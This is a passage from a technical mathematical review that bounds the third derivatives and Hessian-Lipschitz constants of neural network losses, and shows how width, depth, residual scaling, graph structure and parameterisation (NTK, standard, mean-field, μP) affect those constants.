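The constant does not have to depend on layer widths in this way. The following calculation, which is this reference's own, replaces the two-point comparison with derivatives along a straight line, W_j(t) = W_j + tU_j, and tracks the lengths of whole vectors instead of individual entries. Checking along lines is enough, as Carmon and colleagues note. *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (2025) uses the same method one derivative lower to bound the Hessian with constants that depend on depth but not on layer widths. *The Landscape of Deep Learning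 Algorithms* (2017) gives an older bound of that order, with an explicit β for deep networks, using Frobenius norms.

Let a_j = W_j(t)z_{j−1} be the input to the activation functions of layer j. Since W_j(t) is linear in t, its second derivative is zero, and the product rule gives

- a_j′ = U_j z_{j−1} + W_j z_{j−1}′
- a_j″ = 2U_j z_{j−1}′ + W_j z_{j−1}″
- a_j‴ = 3U_j z_{j−1}″ + W_j z_{j−1}‴

Applying the activation function and differentiating three times gives

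- z_j′ = φ′ ⊙ a_j′
- z_j″ = φ″ ⊙ a_j′ ⊙ a_j′ + φ′ ⊙ a_j″
- z_j‴ = φ‴ ⊙ a_j′ ⊙ a_j′ ⊙ a_j′ + 3φ″ ⊙ a_j′ ⊙ a_j″ + φ′ ⊙ a_j‴

Multiplying a vector entry by entry by numbers no larger than κ stretches it by at most κ, whatever its dimension. The length of v ⊙ w is also at most the product of the lengths of v and w. Let N_j, P_j, Q_j and R_j be bounds on the lengths of z_j and its first three derivatives, and write s_j = ‖W_j‖ and u_j = ‖U_j‖. Then, with

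A = u_j N_{j−1} + s_j P_{j−1}, B = 2u_j P_{j−1} + s_j Q_{j−1}, C = 3u_j Q_{j−1} + s_j R_{j−1},

the bounds for layer j are

N_j = κ₀s_j N_{j−1}, P_j = κ₀A, Q_j = κ₁A² + κ₀B, R_j = κ₂A³ + 3κ₁AB + κ₀C.

The recursion starts from N₀ = ‖x‖ and P₀ = Q₀ = R₀ = 0, and no layer width appears in it. The activation functions must again be zero at zero, but this condition is needed only for the bound N_j.

Setting every constant, every spectral norm and every u_j to 1 gives the following bounds.

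| Layer | Output | First derivative | Second derivative | Third derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 30 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 177 |

In the third layer, for example, A = 3, B = 11 and C = 51, so R₃ = 27 + 99 + 51 = 177.

A perturbation of total length 1 cannot move all three layers by 1, so 177 is also an overestimate. R₃ is a cubic polynomial in u₁, u₂ and u₃. Its maximum subject to u₁² + u₂² + u₃² = 1 is about 37, reached when the first layer moves more than either of the others.

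### Comparing 177 with 10²⁸

G bounds the change in one layer's block of the loss Hessian, measured in the Frobenius norm, while 177 bounds the third derivative of the output. Converting one bound to the other takes two steps.

For a loss whose own three constants are all 1, its third derivative along the line is at most P³ + 3PQ + R = 27 + 180 + 177 = 384, with P, Q and R taken at the last layer. This bounds ρ in the spectral norm for the full loss Hessian, and hence for each block. The bound holds between any two weight vectors whose layers all have spectral norm at most 1. The segment joining them stays within that set, so the calculation needs no factor like e⁶.

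The second step converts the spectral norm to the Frobenius norm. For a single example, the loss depends on W_i only through the 100 entries of W_i z_{i−1}, so each block has rank at most 100, and the difference between two such blocks has rank at most 200. The Frobenius norm is therefore at most √200, about 14.1, times the spectral norm, compared with the factor of 100 that the block's 10⁴ rows alone would give. This raises the constant from 384 to about 5,400, compared with 2.9 × 10²⁸. Limiting the total length of the perturbation to 1, as above, lowers the two constants to about 77 and 1,100.

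Without the factor of 10²⁴ from the widths, G would be about 29,000, roughly five times 5,400. Nearly the whole gap therefore comes from the width factors, which enter the proof at three points.

The bound on entrywise products loosens the constant most. The length of φ′ ⊙ v is at most κ₀ times the length of v, but Ju and colleagues bound it by the length of φ′ times the length of v. If φ′ contains 100 slopes, each at most κ₀, its length is at most 10κ₀, and the proof uses the still larger value 100κ₀. When κ₀ = 1 and every slope is 1, the product is v itself, so the proof overestimates its length a hundredfold. The proof repeats this step at every layer above the one being differentiated.

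Width also enters where the induction starts. Changing a_i by Δa changes the slopes φ′, which changes the Jacobian of layer i by at most κ₁‖z_{i−1}‖‖Δa‖ in the Frobenius norm. The bound in Ju and colleagues' proof has an additional factor of d_i d_{i−1}, which is 10⁴ here. Width enters a third time when the Hessian block is assembled from its entries. A matrix with 10⁴ rows and columns has a Frobenius norm of at most 10⁴ times its largest entry, but the proof multiplies by 10⁸. The final formula replaces all these powers with the cube of the product of all the widths.

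Some dependence on width is unavoidable in the Frobenius norm, because the Jacobian of a linear layer with respect to its own weights has Frobenius norm exactly √d_i · ‖z_{i−1}‖. The factor √d_i is only 10 for a layer of 100 units, and it does not compound over layers.

Ju and colleagues remark that most of the work in their proof goes into obtaining an explicit formula for G, and that finding only its order would be much simpler. The size of G hardly matters in their uniform convergence lemma, which depends on it only logarithmically, but it matters more in the remainder of their Taylor expansion.

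### Why depth still costs an exponential

With κ₀ and all spectral norms equal to 1, the recursion grows polynomially, eventually like L⁵/5. If κ₀s is greater than 1, where s is the common spectral norm, the signal entering layer j can be (κ₀s)^{j−1} times as long as the input. The term κ₂A³ contains the cube of this length, so each added layer eventually multiplies the bound by about (κ₀s)³. At κ₀s = 1.1 and a depth of 100, the factor (κ₀s)^{3(L−1)} is about 2 × 10¹². For GELU, κ₀ is 1.129, so avoiding this exponential growth requires spectral norms below 0.886.

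Some networks attain this growth, so a better proof cannot remove it. One example is a network with linear hidden layers and a logistic loss. If only the last layer's weights vary, that layer performs logistic regression on the vector z_{L−1}, so its constant is ‖z_{L−1}‖³/(6√3), by the formula from *CaCuTe*. If each hidden layer stretches the signal by exactly s, then ρ is at least s^{3(L−1)}‖x‖³/(6√3). For s = 2, ten layers and an input of length 1, this bound is 1.3 × 10⁷. The example requires every hidden layer to stretch its input by the maximum amount, which trained or randomly initialised networks need not do. For wide networks near a random initialisation, *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) restates a result that the norm of the model Hessian shrinks as the width grows.

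Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, change the recursion. Let z_j = z_{j−1} + αφ(W_j z_{j−1}), where α scales the branch that contains the weights. Each layer now multiplies a perturbation by at most 1 + ακ₀s, where the 1 comes from the direct connection. With α = 1 and κ₀s = 1, this factor is 2, so the worst case for an unscaled residual network grows exponentially with depth even when every spectral norm is 1. *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (2026) removes this growth by setting α = 1/K, where K is the number of layers. The factor for the whole network is then at most (1 + C/K)^K ≤ e^C, where C bounds how much each branch can stretch a perturbation before scaling.

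That result concerns first derivatives, but the line calculation extends it to third derivatives, because the bounds for layer j are those for layer j − 1 plus α times the earlier A, B and C expressions. The table gives the resulting bound on the third derivative of the output when all κ constants, u_j and ‖x‖ equal 1.

| Network | L = 3 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No residual connections, spectral norms 1 | 177 | 35,128 |
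| No residual connections, spectral norms 2 | 3,750 | 4.9 × 10¹¹ |
| Residual, α = 1, spectral norms 1 | 1,173 | 5.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Residual, α = 1/L, spectral norms 1 | 22 | 77 |

In the last row, the bound rises with depth but stays below a limit of about 140. As depth goes to infinity, the recursion becomes a system of differential equations with an exact solution, and the corresponding limits for the first and second derivatives are e and 2e². Under the milder scaling α = 1/√L, the bound has no such limit, because the factor (1 + 1/√L)^L grows roughly like e^{√L} and is already about 14,000 at 100 layers.

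### The same induction for graph networks

A graph neural network computes a vector for each node of a graph, and each layer mixes the vectors of neighbouring nodes. Ju, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, extend the layerwise argument to these networks. Their layer has three activation functions and two weight matrices, one applied to the original node features and the other to the mixed vectors from the layer below. A fixed diffusion matrix P, such as the graph's adjacency matrix, mixes the vectors. They state that all three activation functions are centred at zero, the condition missing from the earlier paper.

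The induction again goes from outputs to Jacobians to Hessians. It shows that the Hessian of each layer's output changes by at most a constant times the sum of the spectral norms of all the weight changes. This time the constant is not explicit. Ju and colleagues require only that it does not grow with the number of training examples or with the confidence level, so it may depend on the widths, the depth, the weights and the graph. They write out only the second derivatives taken twice with respect to the same weight, which are the diagonal entries of the Hessian. These are enough for its trace, and the other entries have the same form.

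The paper does give explicit bounds on first derivatives and on the diagonal second derivatives, and there the authors handle entrywise products by the largest entry. The bound on the Jacobian of layer j with respect to the mixing weights of layer i is

κ₀^{3(j−i+1)} √d_i ‖P‖^{j−i+1} ‖H_{i−1}‖_F ‖W_{i+1}‖⋯‖W_j‖,

where H_{i−1} holds the node vectors entering layer i. The only width in it is √d_i, the factor that the Frobenius norm makes unavoidable. The sum of the diagonal second derivatives has a factor d_i. Ju and colleagues do not take this improved bookkeeping to the third order, but nothing prevents it. Along a line in weight space, each graph layer multiplies a perturbation from below by at most κ₀³‖P‖‖W_t‖, and the recursion proceeds as before.

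The graph therefore contributes one more factor per layer, the spectral norm of P. Earlier bounds instead used the maximum degree, the largest number of neighbours of any node. The norm of the adjacency matrix lies between the square root of the maximum degree and the maximum degree. For a star with 100 leaves, the norm is 10 and the maximum degree is 100, so over four mixing layers the factors are 10⁴ and 10⁸. If P is the adjacency matrix normalised by the degrees on both sides, its norm is at most 1 and the graph does not increase the bound. Exponential growth with depth does again occur in the worst case. On complete graphs with linear activation functions, Ju and colleagues construct data for which the generalisation gap grows in proportion to ‖P‖^{L−1} times the product of the weight norms.

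### Third-order bounds with respect to inputs

The closest recent work on explicit third-order bounds concerns derivatives with respect to a network's inputs. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, give a rule for computing each unit's Hessian-Lipschitz constant from the constants of the layer below. To their knowledge, this is the first computationally tractable algorithm for bounding this constant. The formula for G is older, but it treats the weights as the variables.

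For one unit with incoming weight vector w, the rule has the same three parts as the line calculation: a κ₂ term with the cube of the Lipschitz constant of the layer below, κ₁ terms pairing first- and second-order constants, and a κ₀ term that passes on the third-order constants. The κ₀ term sums |w_i| times the constant of unit i over all units in the layer below. If that layer has m units, Σ|w_i| can be as large as √m‖w‖₂, so some width dependence returns. Tracking the norm of the whole layer's vector avoids this sum but loses the information about individual units.

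*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) avoids exponential growth by using 1-Lipschitz hidden layers, which never increase the distance between two inputs. Every product of layer Jacobians therefore has norm at most 1. The proof expands the Hessian as a sum over layers, once from the input forwards and once from the output backwards, and combines the two expansions to bound the third derivative.

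Entesari and Fazlyab also work out when third-order information is worth having. For a step of length ε, their bound on a function from its gradient, its Hessian and ρ is at least as good as the bound from the gradient and β whenever

ε ≤ 3(β − λ)/ρ,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the starting point, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative. The inequality holds for any smooth function, so it applies to weights as well. In the three-layer example, the loss has β at most 9 + 20 = 29. Where λ is close to zero, ρ = 384 makes the quadratic expansion the better bound for steps up to about 0.23. For steps within a single layer G is also a valid ρ, and with G the limit is 3 × 10⁻²⁷.

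## How width and scaling change the constants

The bounds in the previous section cover the worst possible weights, and the recursion behind them does not involve layer width. Wide networks with random initial weights are far from that worst case. In the scaling that most theory uses, their model Hessian and its rate of change both shrink like 1/√m as the width m grows. But the same network, parameterized with a different scaling, can have a ρ that grows in proportion to m.

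### One hidden layer

Take a network with one hidden layer of m units, a single number x as input and a single output:

f(w) = (1/√m) Σᵢ vᵢ φ(wᵢx).

The output weights vᵢ are random signs, +1 or −1, and training changes only the hidden weights wᵢ, which start as independent standard normal draws. A sum of m terms with random signs typically has size √m, so the factor 1/√m keeps the initial output of order one. Theorists call this form the NTK parameterisation, after the neural tangent kernel, which is the inner product of the output's gradients at two inputs. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the kernel determines how training on one example changes the prediction for another.

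Each hidden weight affects only its own unit, so the model Hessian is diagonal, with entries vᵢφ″(wᵢx)x²/√m. The third derivative is also diagonal, with entries vᵢφ‴(wᵢx)x³/√m. The norm of a diagonal array is its largest entry in absolute value, so their norms are at most κ₁x²/√m and κ₂|x|³/√m. For tanh with |x| = 1 and m = 10,000, these bounds are 0.770/100 = 0.0077 and 2/100 = 0.02.

The gradient does not shrink in this way. Its squared length is the average of φ′(wᵢx)²x² over the units. For tanh at standard normal weights this average is about 0.464, so the length is about 0.68 at any large width. Since the length never exceeds 1, the weights must move a distance of at least 1 to change the output by 1. If 10,000 weights share that distance equally, each moves by 0.01. Over a distance of 1, the output differs from its linear approximation by at most ½ × 0.0077, or about 0.004.

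The Frobenius norm of the model Hessian, however, hardly changes with width. The Hessian's 10,000 diagonal entries are small, but together they give a norm of about 0.55. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2019) prove a similar result for deep networks in *The asymptotic spectrum of the Hessian of DNN throughout training*. In the wide limit, the part of the loss Hessian that contains the model Hessian has a non-zero sum of squared eigenvalues while the network still makes errors, but the sums of their third and higher powers vanish. The model Hessian's rate of change is small even in the Frobenius norm, at least with one hidden layer. For a unit vector u, the matrix T[u] is diagonal with entries at most 0.02|uᵢ|, so its Frobenius norm is also at most 0.02.

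Training the output weights as well adds Hessian entries that couple each unit's input and output weights. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, bounds the Hessian of this network by (κ₁A‖x‖² + 2κ₀‖x‖)/√m, where A is the largest output weight. Zhu proved this in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. For tanh with A = 1 and ‖x‖ = 1, the bound is 0.028 at m = 10,000.

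### The largest entry and the length of a vector

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, extend the 1/√m law to deep networks with a linear output layer. Let α_l be the vector of values that layer l outputs, let L count the hidden layers, and let s bound the factor by which one layer can stretch a change in its input. At any weights, the model Hessian satisfies

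‖∇²f‖ ≤ C₁ Q₂₂₁ Q_∞ + C₂ Q_L/√m,

with C₁ = L(L²s^{2L} + Ls^L + 1) and C₂ = Ls^L. The bound contains three quantities:

- Q_∞ is the largest single entry of ∂f/∂α_l over all layers, so it limits how strongly the output responds to any one unit.
- Q_L is the largest spectral norm of the derivative of a layer's output with respect to that layer's own weights.
- Q₂₂₁ measures the second derivatives of individual layers, multiplied by the first derivatives that link them to the weights, in a norm that adds up absolute values over the units of a layer.

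By the chain rule, the Hessian of a model with one hidden layer is Σ_k c_k∇²α_k, where α_k is the value of unit k and c_k = ∂f/∂α_k. The curvature of f in a unit direction u is at most the largest |c_k| times Σ_k|uᵀ∇²α_k u|. This sum does not grow with width, because unit k contributes at most κ₁x²u_k² and the u_k² add up to 1. The bound therefore depends on c only through its largest absolute entry. But the gradient has one entry c_kφ′(w_kx)x per unit, so its length depends on the length of the whole vector c. The law comes from the gap between the length of c and its largest absolute entry. For example, a vector of 10,000 entries equal to ±0.01 has length 1 and largest absolute entry 0.01.

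The same gap appears in deep networks with random initial weights. Liu and colleagues prove that Q_∞ is of order 1/√m up to logarithmic factors, while Q_L and Q₂₂₁ stay bounded. The logarithms come from the largest random weights. For example, the largest of 10,000 standard normal output weights has magnitude about 4, whereas ±1 weights all have magnitude 1. With high probability over the initial weights, the result holds throughout a Euclidean ball of any fixed radius R around them. It also covers residual networks and convolutional networks, whose width is the number of channels. The narrowest hidden layer determines the rate.

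Liu and colleagues point out that the Euclidean distance the weights travel under gradient descent does not shrink as the network gets wider. It is at least the initial error divided by the largest gradient length, as in the example above. A wide network is nearly linear because its curvature over that distance shrinks. Some authors have wrongly attributed the near-linearity to how little each weight moves, which is only about 1/√m.

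Their theorem covers derivatives only up to second order, and a small model Hessian can still change quickly. If φ‴ is bounded, the straight-line calculation from the previous section also bounds the third derivative. In that section's notation, a layer with activation inputs a contributes Σ_k c_k(φ‴a_k′³ + 3φ″a_k′a_k″) to f‴. Near the initial weights, the vectors a′ and a″ have lengths bounded independently of width, so this sum is at most a constant times the largest |c_k|. All other contributions come from changes in the weight matrices, and each carries an explicit factor 1/√m. The third derivative of the output is therefore also of order 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors, in the same ball.

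### From the model to the loss

For a network with a single output, the formula given earlier for the third derivative of the squared error along a line is a special case. For any loss ℓ(f), the third derivative is

ℓ‴f′³ + 3ℓ″f′f″ + ℓ′f‴.

The primes on ℓ mark derivatives with respect to the output. The largest values of |f′|, |f″| and |f‴| over unit directions are the norms just discussed. In the NTK parameterisation, the term with f′³ therefore stays of order one as the width m grows, while the other two shrink like 1/√m.

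The only term that survives at large width contains the factor ℓ‴, which is zero for squared error but not for cross-entropy. The table gives the resulting bounds for the tanh network with one hidden layer, fixed output weights and |x| = 1. The squared-error column assumes that the prediction error is at most 1.

| Width m | Model Hessian | Model third derivative | ρ, squared error ½(f − y)² | ρ, logistic loss |
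|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.077 | 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.0077 | 0.02 | 0.043 | 0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00077 | 0.002 | 0.0043 | 0.099 |

Under squared error, the smoothness constant β behaves differently, because the Gauss-Newton term alone has eigenvalue 0.464 at the initial weights, whatever the width. The loss of a very wide network is therefore nearly quadratic within the ball, with nonzero curvature that hardly changes from place to place.

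With the logistic loss, the bound on ρ approaches 0.096 as width grows, which is the constant for logistic regression on an input of length 1. In the wide limit, the network is a linear model whose input is its own gradient vector. Near the initial weights, that vector has length 0.68, so the constant is 0.68³ × 0.096, about 0.03, and extra width cannot reduce it further. This case is more relevant to classifiers, which usually train with cross-entropy.

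### Depth, radius and normalisation

The constant in front of 1/√m can be very large. *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (2024) restates the bound of Liu and colleagues as e^{O(L)}R^{3L}/√m. With ten layers and a radius of R = 2, the factor R^{3L} alone is about 10⁹. *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (2025) gives a version whose constant does not depend on the radius, though a larger radius raises the width that the bound requires.

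*Restricted Strong Convexity of Deep Learning Models with Smooth Activations* (Banerjee, Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues, 2022) sharpens the dependence on depth. Its bound is c_H/√m, where c_H grows like a polynomial in L times 1 + γ^{2L}, and γ = σ₁ + R/√m. Here γ limits how much one layer can stretch a signal. The term σ₁ bounds the spectral norm of a random initial weight matrix divided by √m, and R/√m is the most that training can add. If γ is at most 1, c_H grows only polynomially with L.

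The bound from Banerjee and colleagues also covers a larger region, because it limits only the spectral norm of each layer's change, while Liu and colleagues limit the Euclidean length of the whole weight change. For the hidden layers, Banerjee and colleagues' radius R (their ρ) can be anything below √m, provided that σ₁ is at most 1 − R/√m. The output layer has a separate radius, which must not grow with width.

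Their explicit formula still gives a large constant. For ten tanh layers with γ = 1 and an output-layer radius of 1, c_H is about 3,900, so the bound on the Hessian is 39 at width 10,000 and falls below 1 only at a width of about 15 million.

Keeping γ at 1 also shrinks the signal passing through the network. The spectral norm of a large square Gaussian matrix is about twice the factor by which it stretches a typical vector, so a network with σ₁ ≤ 1 shrinks its signal by about half or more at each layer. After ten tanh layers, at most about a thousandth of the signal remains. With weights of variance 1, the usual choice in the NTK parameterisation, σ₁ is about 2.1 at width 10,000, and γ^{2L} is about 3.4 million for ten layers.

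Banerjee and colleagues also scale the output layer differently from Liu and colleagues. Their output weight vector starts with length 1, whereas a vector of m standard normal entries would have length about √m, so their output is about √m times smaller. As a result, the hidden layers' part of their gradient bound carries a factor 1/√m, like the Hessian. The theorem therefore does not show that the curvature is small compared with the hidden layers' gradient, the condition that makes a network nearly linear in those weights.

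Weight normalisation removes the exponential dependence on depth L by changing the architecture. It divides each unit's incoming weight vector by its length, so only the vector's direction matters. A matrix with m rows of length 1 has spectral norm at most √m, which the factor 1/√m in each layer cancels. *Optimization and Generalization Guarantees for Weight Normalization* (Cisneros-Velarde, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives a Hessian bound proportional to L³/(√m·min(μ, μ²)), where μ is the length of the shortest weight vector in the hidden layers. The bound holds for all non-zero hidden weights, as long as the output weights stay within a fixed distance of their initial values and the activation function is zero at zero. The sigmoid does not meet this last condition, and its bound has an extra term that does not shrink with width.

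The factor μ arises because multiplying a weight vector by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged, but a step of the same length then turns the vector by only a tenth of the angle. Each differentiation with respect to that vector therefore contributes a factor of 1/10, so the third derivative becomes 1,000 times smaller. There is also no global ρ, because the derivatives grow without limit as a weight vector shrinks towards zero.

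The law also holds without regular layers. *Transition to Linearity of General Neural Networks with Directed Acyclic Graph Architecture* covers any network whose connections contain no cycles, and defines its width as the smallest number of inputs to any unit beyond the first layer. The Hessian again tends to zero in a ball of fixed radius as this width grows, provided that no unit has more inputs than some fixed power of the width. The proof writes each unit's Hessian as a sum of fixed matrices multiplied by random Gaussian weights and bounds the norm of that sum, because the largest-entry argument gives only a trivial bound when the numbers of inputs differ widely.

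### Where the Hessian stops shrinking

An activation function on the output is enough to break the law. If g = ψ(f), with f a wide network as above, the Hessian of g splits in the same way as the loss Hessian:

∇²g = ψ″(f)∇f∇fᵀ + ψ′(f)∇²f.

The second term shrinks with width, but the first does not, because the length of ∇f does not shrink. In the tanh example with a sigmoid on the output, the first term can reach 0.096 × 0.464, or 0.045, at any width. At m = 10,000, the second is at most 0.25 × 0.0077, or 0.0019. Liu and colleagues tested this effect by training ReLU networks of widths from 30 to a million on 60 synthetic data points and measuring how much the tangent kernel changed. As width grew, the relative change fell towards zero with a linear output but remained large with a softmax or swish output. Gradient descent still converged, since convergence does not require a nearly linear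 model.

A narrow layer in the middle of a network has a similar effect. Suppose every signal passes through a single unit with value b. The layers above it compute some function h(b), and with random weights h″ is typically of order one however wide those layers are. The full Hessian then contains h″(b)∇b∇bᵀ, which does not shrink. For one such network, Liu and colleagues prove that the Hessian norm stays above a positive constant with high probability. In their experiments, with the other layers fixed at 10,000 units, the change in the tangent kernel fell roughly as one over the square root of the narrow layer's width.

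*Transition to Linearity of General Neural Networks* shows that a few units with few inputs do not prevent the transition to linearity. This agrees with the result for a one-unit layer, because every unit in the layer after it has a single input, so units with few inputs are not a small minority.

### The same network in other units

Common initialisations give the weights between two layers of width m a variance of 1/m and omit the factor 1/√m from the network. This standard parameterisation describes the same functions as the NTK parameterisation with weights √m times smaller, so every derivative with respect to a weight is √m times larger. The mean-field parameterisation keeps the weights at their NTK size but divides the output by a further √m, and uses a learning rate m times larger to compensate.

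The table shows the effect of width and scaling on the network with one hidden layer and fixed output weights. In the standard column, all hidden weights are rescaled by 1/√m. Entries are orders of magnitude near the initial weights. The last four rows assume squared error with a target of order one.

| Quantity | NTK | Standard | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the output | 1 | √m | 1/√m |
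| Model Hessian | 1/√m | √m | 1/m |
| Model third derivative | 1/√m | m | 1/m |
| β | 1 | m | 1/m |
| ρ | 1/√m | m | 1/m |
| Distance d needed to fit the target | 1 | 1/√m | √m |
| ρd/β | 1/√m | 1/√m | √m |

Comparing ρ alone is misleading, because the mean-field network has the smallest ρ but its weights move furthest during training. The last row, ρd/β, divides the largest possible change in curvature during training by the curvature itself, so it does not depend on the units of the weights. This ratio is the same in the first two columns, which describe the same network. In the mean-field column it grows with width, so ρ no longer guarantees that the curvature stays roughly constant.

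Jacot and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for deep mean-field networks. After they account for the larger learning rate, the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian keeps its size, while the part containing the model Hessian grows by a factor of √m compared with the NTK case, so the spectral norm of that second part should no longer vanish. Their calculation covers only the initial weights, and its limits for the whole Hessian rest on a conjecture about networks whose layers all widen together.

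The size of the Hessian depends on how distance is measured as well as on the units. Zhu measures a step in the two-layer network by the largest movement of any unit's weights, so moving every unit's weights by 1 is a step of length 1. The norm of the Hessian is then of order √m. For tanh at m = 10,000 and ‖x‖ = 1, it is at least 200, compared with at most 0.028 in Euclidean distance while the output weights are at most 1. The two figures are compatible because Zhu's step of length 1 has Euclidean length √20,000, about 141. A proof mixes the two measures if it combines a 1/√m Hessian bound with a limit on how far individual units move.

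The same issue arises for training methods that limit each update by a matrix norm. *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I* (2026) measures the input and output of each weight matrix with averaged norms of orders p and q, and finds that its bound on β grows with width m like m^max(0, 2/q − 1/p). The bound grows like √m when p = q = 2 and does not depend on width when q ≥ 2p.

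### Curvature in the directions that training takes

In the NTK parameterisation, the 1/√m law describes the worst direction. In the one-hidden-layer example, a step in that direction changes a single hidden weight, while a gradient descent step changes all of them. The curvature of f along its own gradient, ∇fᵀ∇²f∇f, is a sum of m terms with random signs, divided by m^{3/2}, so its typical size is of order 1/m. For tanh at m = 10,000, its typical size is 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, while the bound from the spectral norm is 0.0036, more than a hundred times larger.

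*Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy* (Huang and Yau, 2019) proves the corresponding result for deep networks with smooth activations. The tangent kernel changes at a rate given by a kernel with three inputs, which changes at a rate given by one with four inputs, and so on. The kernel with r inputs contains derivatives of the output up to order r − 1, and is at most of order m^{1−r/2}, up to logarithms. When r is odd, its leading part at initialisation is zero, which makes it smaller by a further factor of √m. The tangent kernel therefore changes at a rate of order 1/m, as earlier experiments had suggested, whereas earlier proofs gave only a bound of order 1/√m. The theorem assumes that any small group of training inputs is linearly independent.

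*Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams* (2019) gives a counting rule for such quantities. The rule applies to averages, over random initial weights, of products of derivatives summed over all the weights. Under this rule, the third derivative combined with three gradients should decay at least as fast as 1/m. Dyer and Gur-Ari measured an exponent of −0.98 in tanh networks with three hidden layers and widths from 128 to 8,192. They prove the rule for linear networks of any depth and for smooth networks with one hidden layer, but it remains a conjecture for deep tanh networks.

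With one hidden layer, the same quantity is easy to compute. At m = 10,000 it is about −4.8 × 10⁻⁵, while the bound from the norm of the third derivative is 0.0063. A gradient step therefore encounters only a small part of the worst case, but a proof that must cover every direction still needs ρ.

Random noise also avoids the worst direction, but its length grows with width. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each of the 10,000 hidden weights moves them a distance of about 10. The Taylor remainder for the output is then bounded by (0.02/6) × 10³, or 3.3. The actual cubic term is a sum of 10,000 independent contributions with mean zero, and its typical size is at most 0.0013. Once the network is wide enough, noise of fixed size per weight also moves the weights outside any ball of fixed radius, and the 1/√m theorems for deep networks no longer apply.

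### Whether the wide limit describes trained networks

The theory guarantees near-linear training only at widths far larger than those used in practice. Zhu's convergence theorem for two-layer tanh networks requires at least 2.5 × 10¹⁵ units for 16 training points and 10¹⁶ for 32. These sufficient widths can be much larger than necessary, so experiments are a better guide. In *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) found across several domains that the infinite-width limit does not predict the behaviour of wide architectures used in practice.

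One reason is that practical networks learn features, meaning that their hidden layers change how they represent the data during training. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) shows that this requires weight updates whose spectral norm scales like √(output width / input width) for each layer. For a square matrix, this norm is of order one in standard units and order √m in NTK units. The fixed ball of Liu and colleagues cannot contain such an update when m is large. The ball of Banerjee and colleagues can, since its radius may be a constant fraction of √m, but over such distances a Hessian of order 1/√m no longer makes the network nearly linear.

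The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, allows feature learning at any width. For one hidden layer, it is the mean-field parameterisation. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) shows that the standard parameterisation has no infinite-width limit with feature learning unless the outputs blow up. Dividing the output by √m and keeping the learning rate of order one fixes this, and rescaling the input layer as well lets every layer learn. According to *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale* (2025), μP is essentially the only scaling in which feature learning is as strong as stability permits.

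Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, compared the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian under μP and the NTK parameterisation. Under μP they multiplied the eigenvalue by m, to match the factor of m in the learning rate. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, this eigenvalue rose during training. Under μP it followed nearly the same curve at every width and settled near 2/η, where η is the learning rate before the factor m. Under the NTK parameterisation it was smaller in wider networks. Results were consistent for vision transformers and GPT-2.

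They also solve a two-layer linear network, which shows where the difference comes from. The largest eigenvalues of the loss Hessian and the tangent kernel differ by at most a multiple of the prediction error. In the NTK parameterisation this multiple is 1/√(mD), where D is the input dimension, so the contribution of the model Hessian vanishes as the width m grows. Under μP the multiple is 1/√D at every width.

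The largest eigenvalue cannot change by more than ρ times the distance moved, so its rise also gives a lower bound on ρ. In units where the distance moved is of order one, a rise that is the same at all widths, as in μP, requires a ρ that does not vanish as width grows. The 1/√m law for squared error therefore cannot hold along the path of a network in μP, though it is consistent with the shrinking rise under the NTK parameterisation.

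The measured effect of depth is milder than the worst-case bounds allow. Noci and colleagues also trained residual networks with each branch scaled by 1/√L, for which the bound in the previous section grows like e^{√L}. With one layer per branch, the largest Hessian eigenvalue followed similar curves at different depths and declined slightly in deeper networks. With two layers per branch, and in vision transformers, the curves for different depths drifted apart during training.

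## When no finite constant exists, and what is measured in training

The 1/√m bounds hold near the initial weights. Over the whole weight space, β and ρ are infinite for practically every network with two or more trained layers, no matter how smooth its activation functions are. A proof that needs a finite constant must therefore restrict training to a region or weaken the assumption. In measurements on transformers, the curvature along the training path also depends on the step size, which worst-case constants do not take into account.

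### Two weights are enough

The two-weight network w₁w₂ from earlier, with the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², has the identity as its activation function, so κ₁ and κ₂ are both zero, their smallest possible value. The Hessian has rows (w₂², 2w₁w₂ − 1) and (2w₁w₂ − 1, w₁²). At w₁ = w₂ = t its eigenvalues are 3t² − 1, in the direction (1, 1), and 1 − t², in the direction (1, −1).

| t | Top eigenvalue | Other eigenvalue | Change in the top eigenvalue per unit of distance |
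|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 26 | −8 | 12.7 |
| 10 | 299 | −99 | 42.4 |

The top eigenvalue grows without limit, so no finite β exists. The last column, 3√2·t, is the rate of change along the diagonal. It also grows without limit, which matches the earlier finding that no finite ρ covers the whole plane.

A bounded activation function does not guarantee a finite constant. For the network w₂·tanh(w₁) with the same loss, the second derivative in w₁ at w₁ = 0 is w₂². With a logistic loss it is w₂²/4. Both grow without limit as w₂ grows. The one-hidden-layer network of the previous section had global constants only because its output weights were fixed, so no trained weight multiplied a signal that depended on another trained weight.

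### What a ball costs

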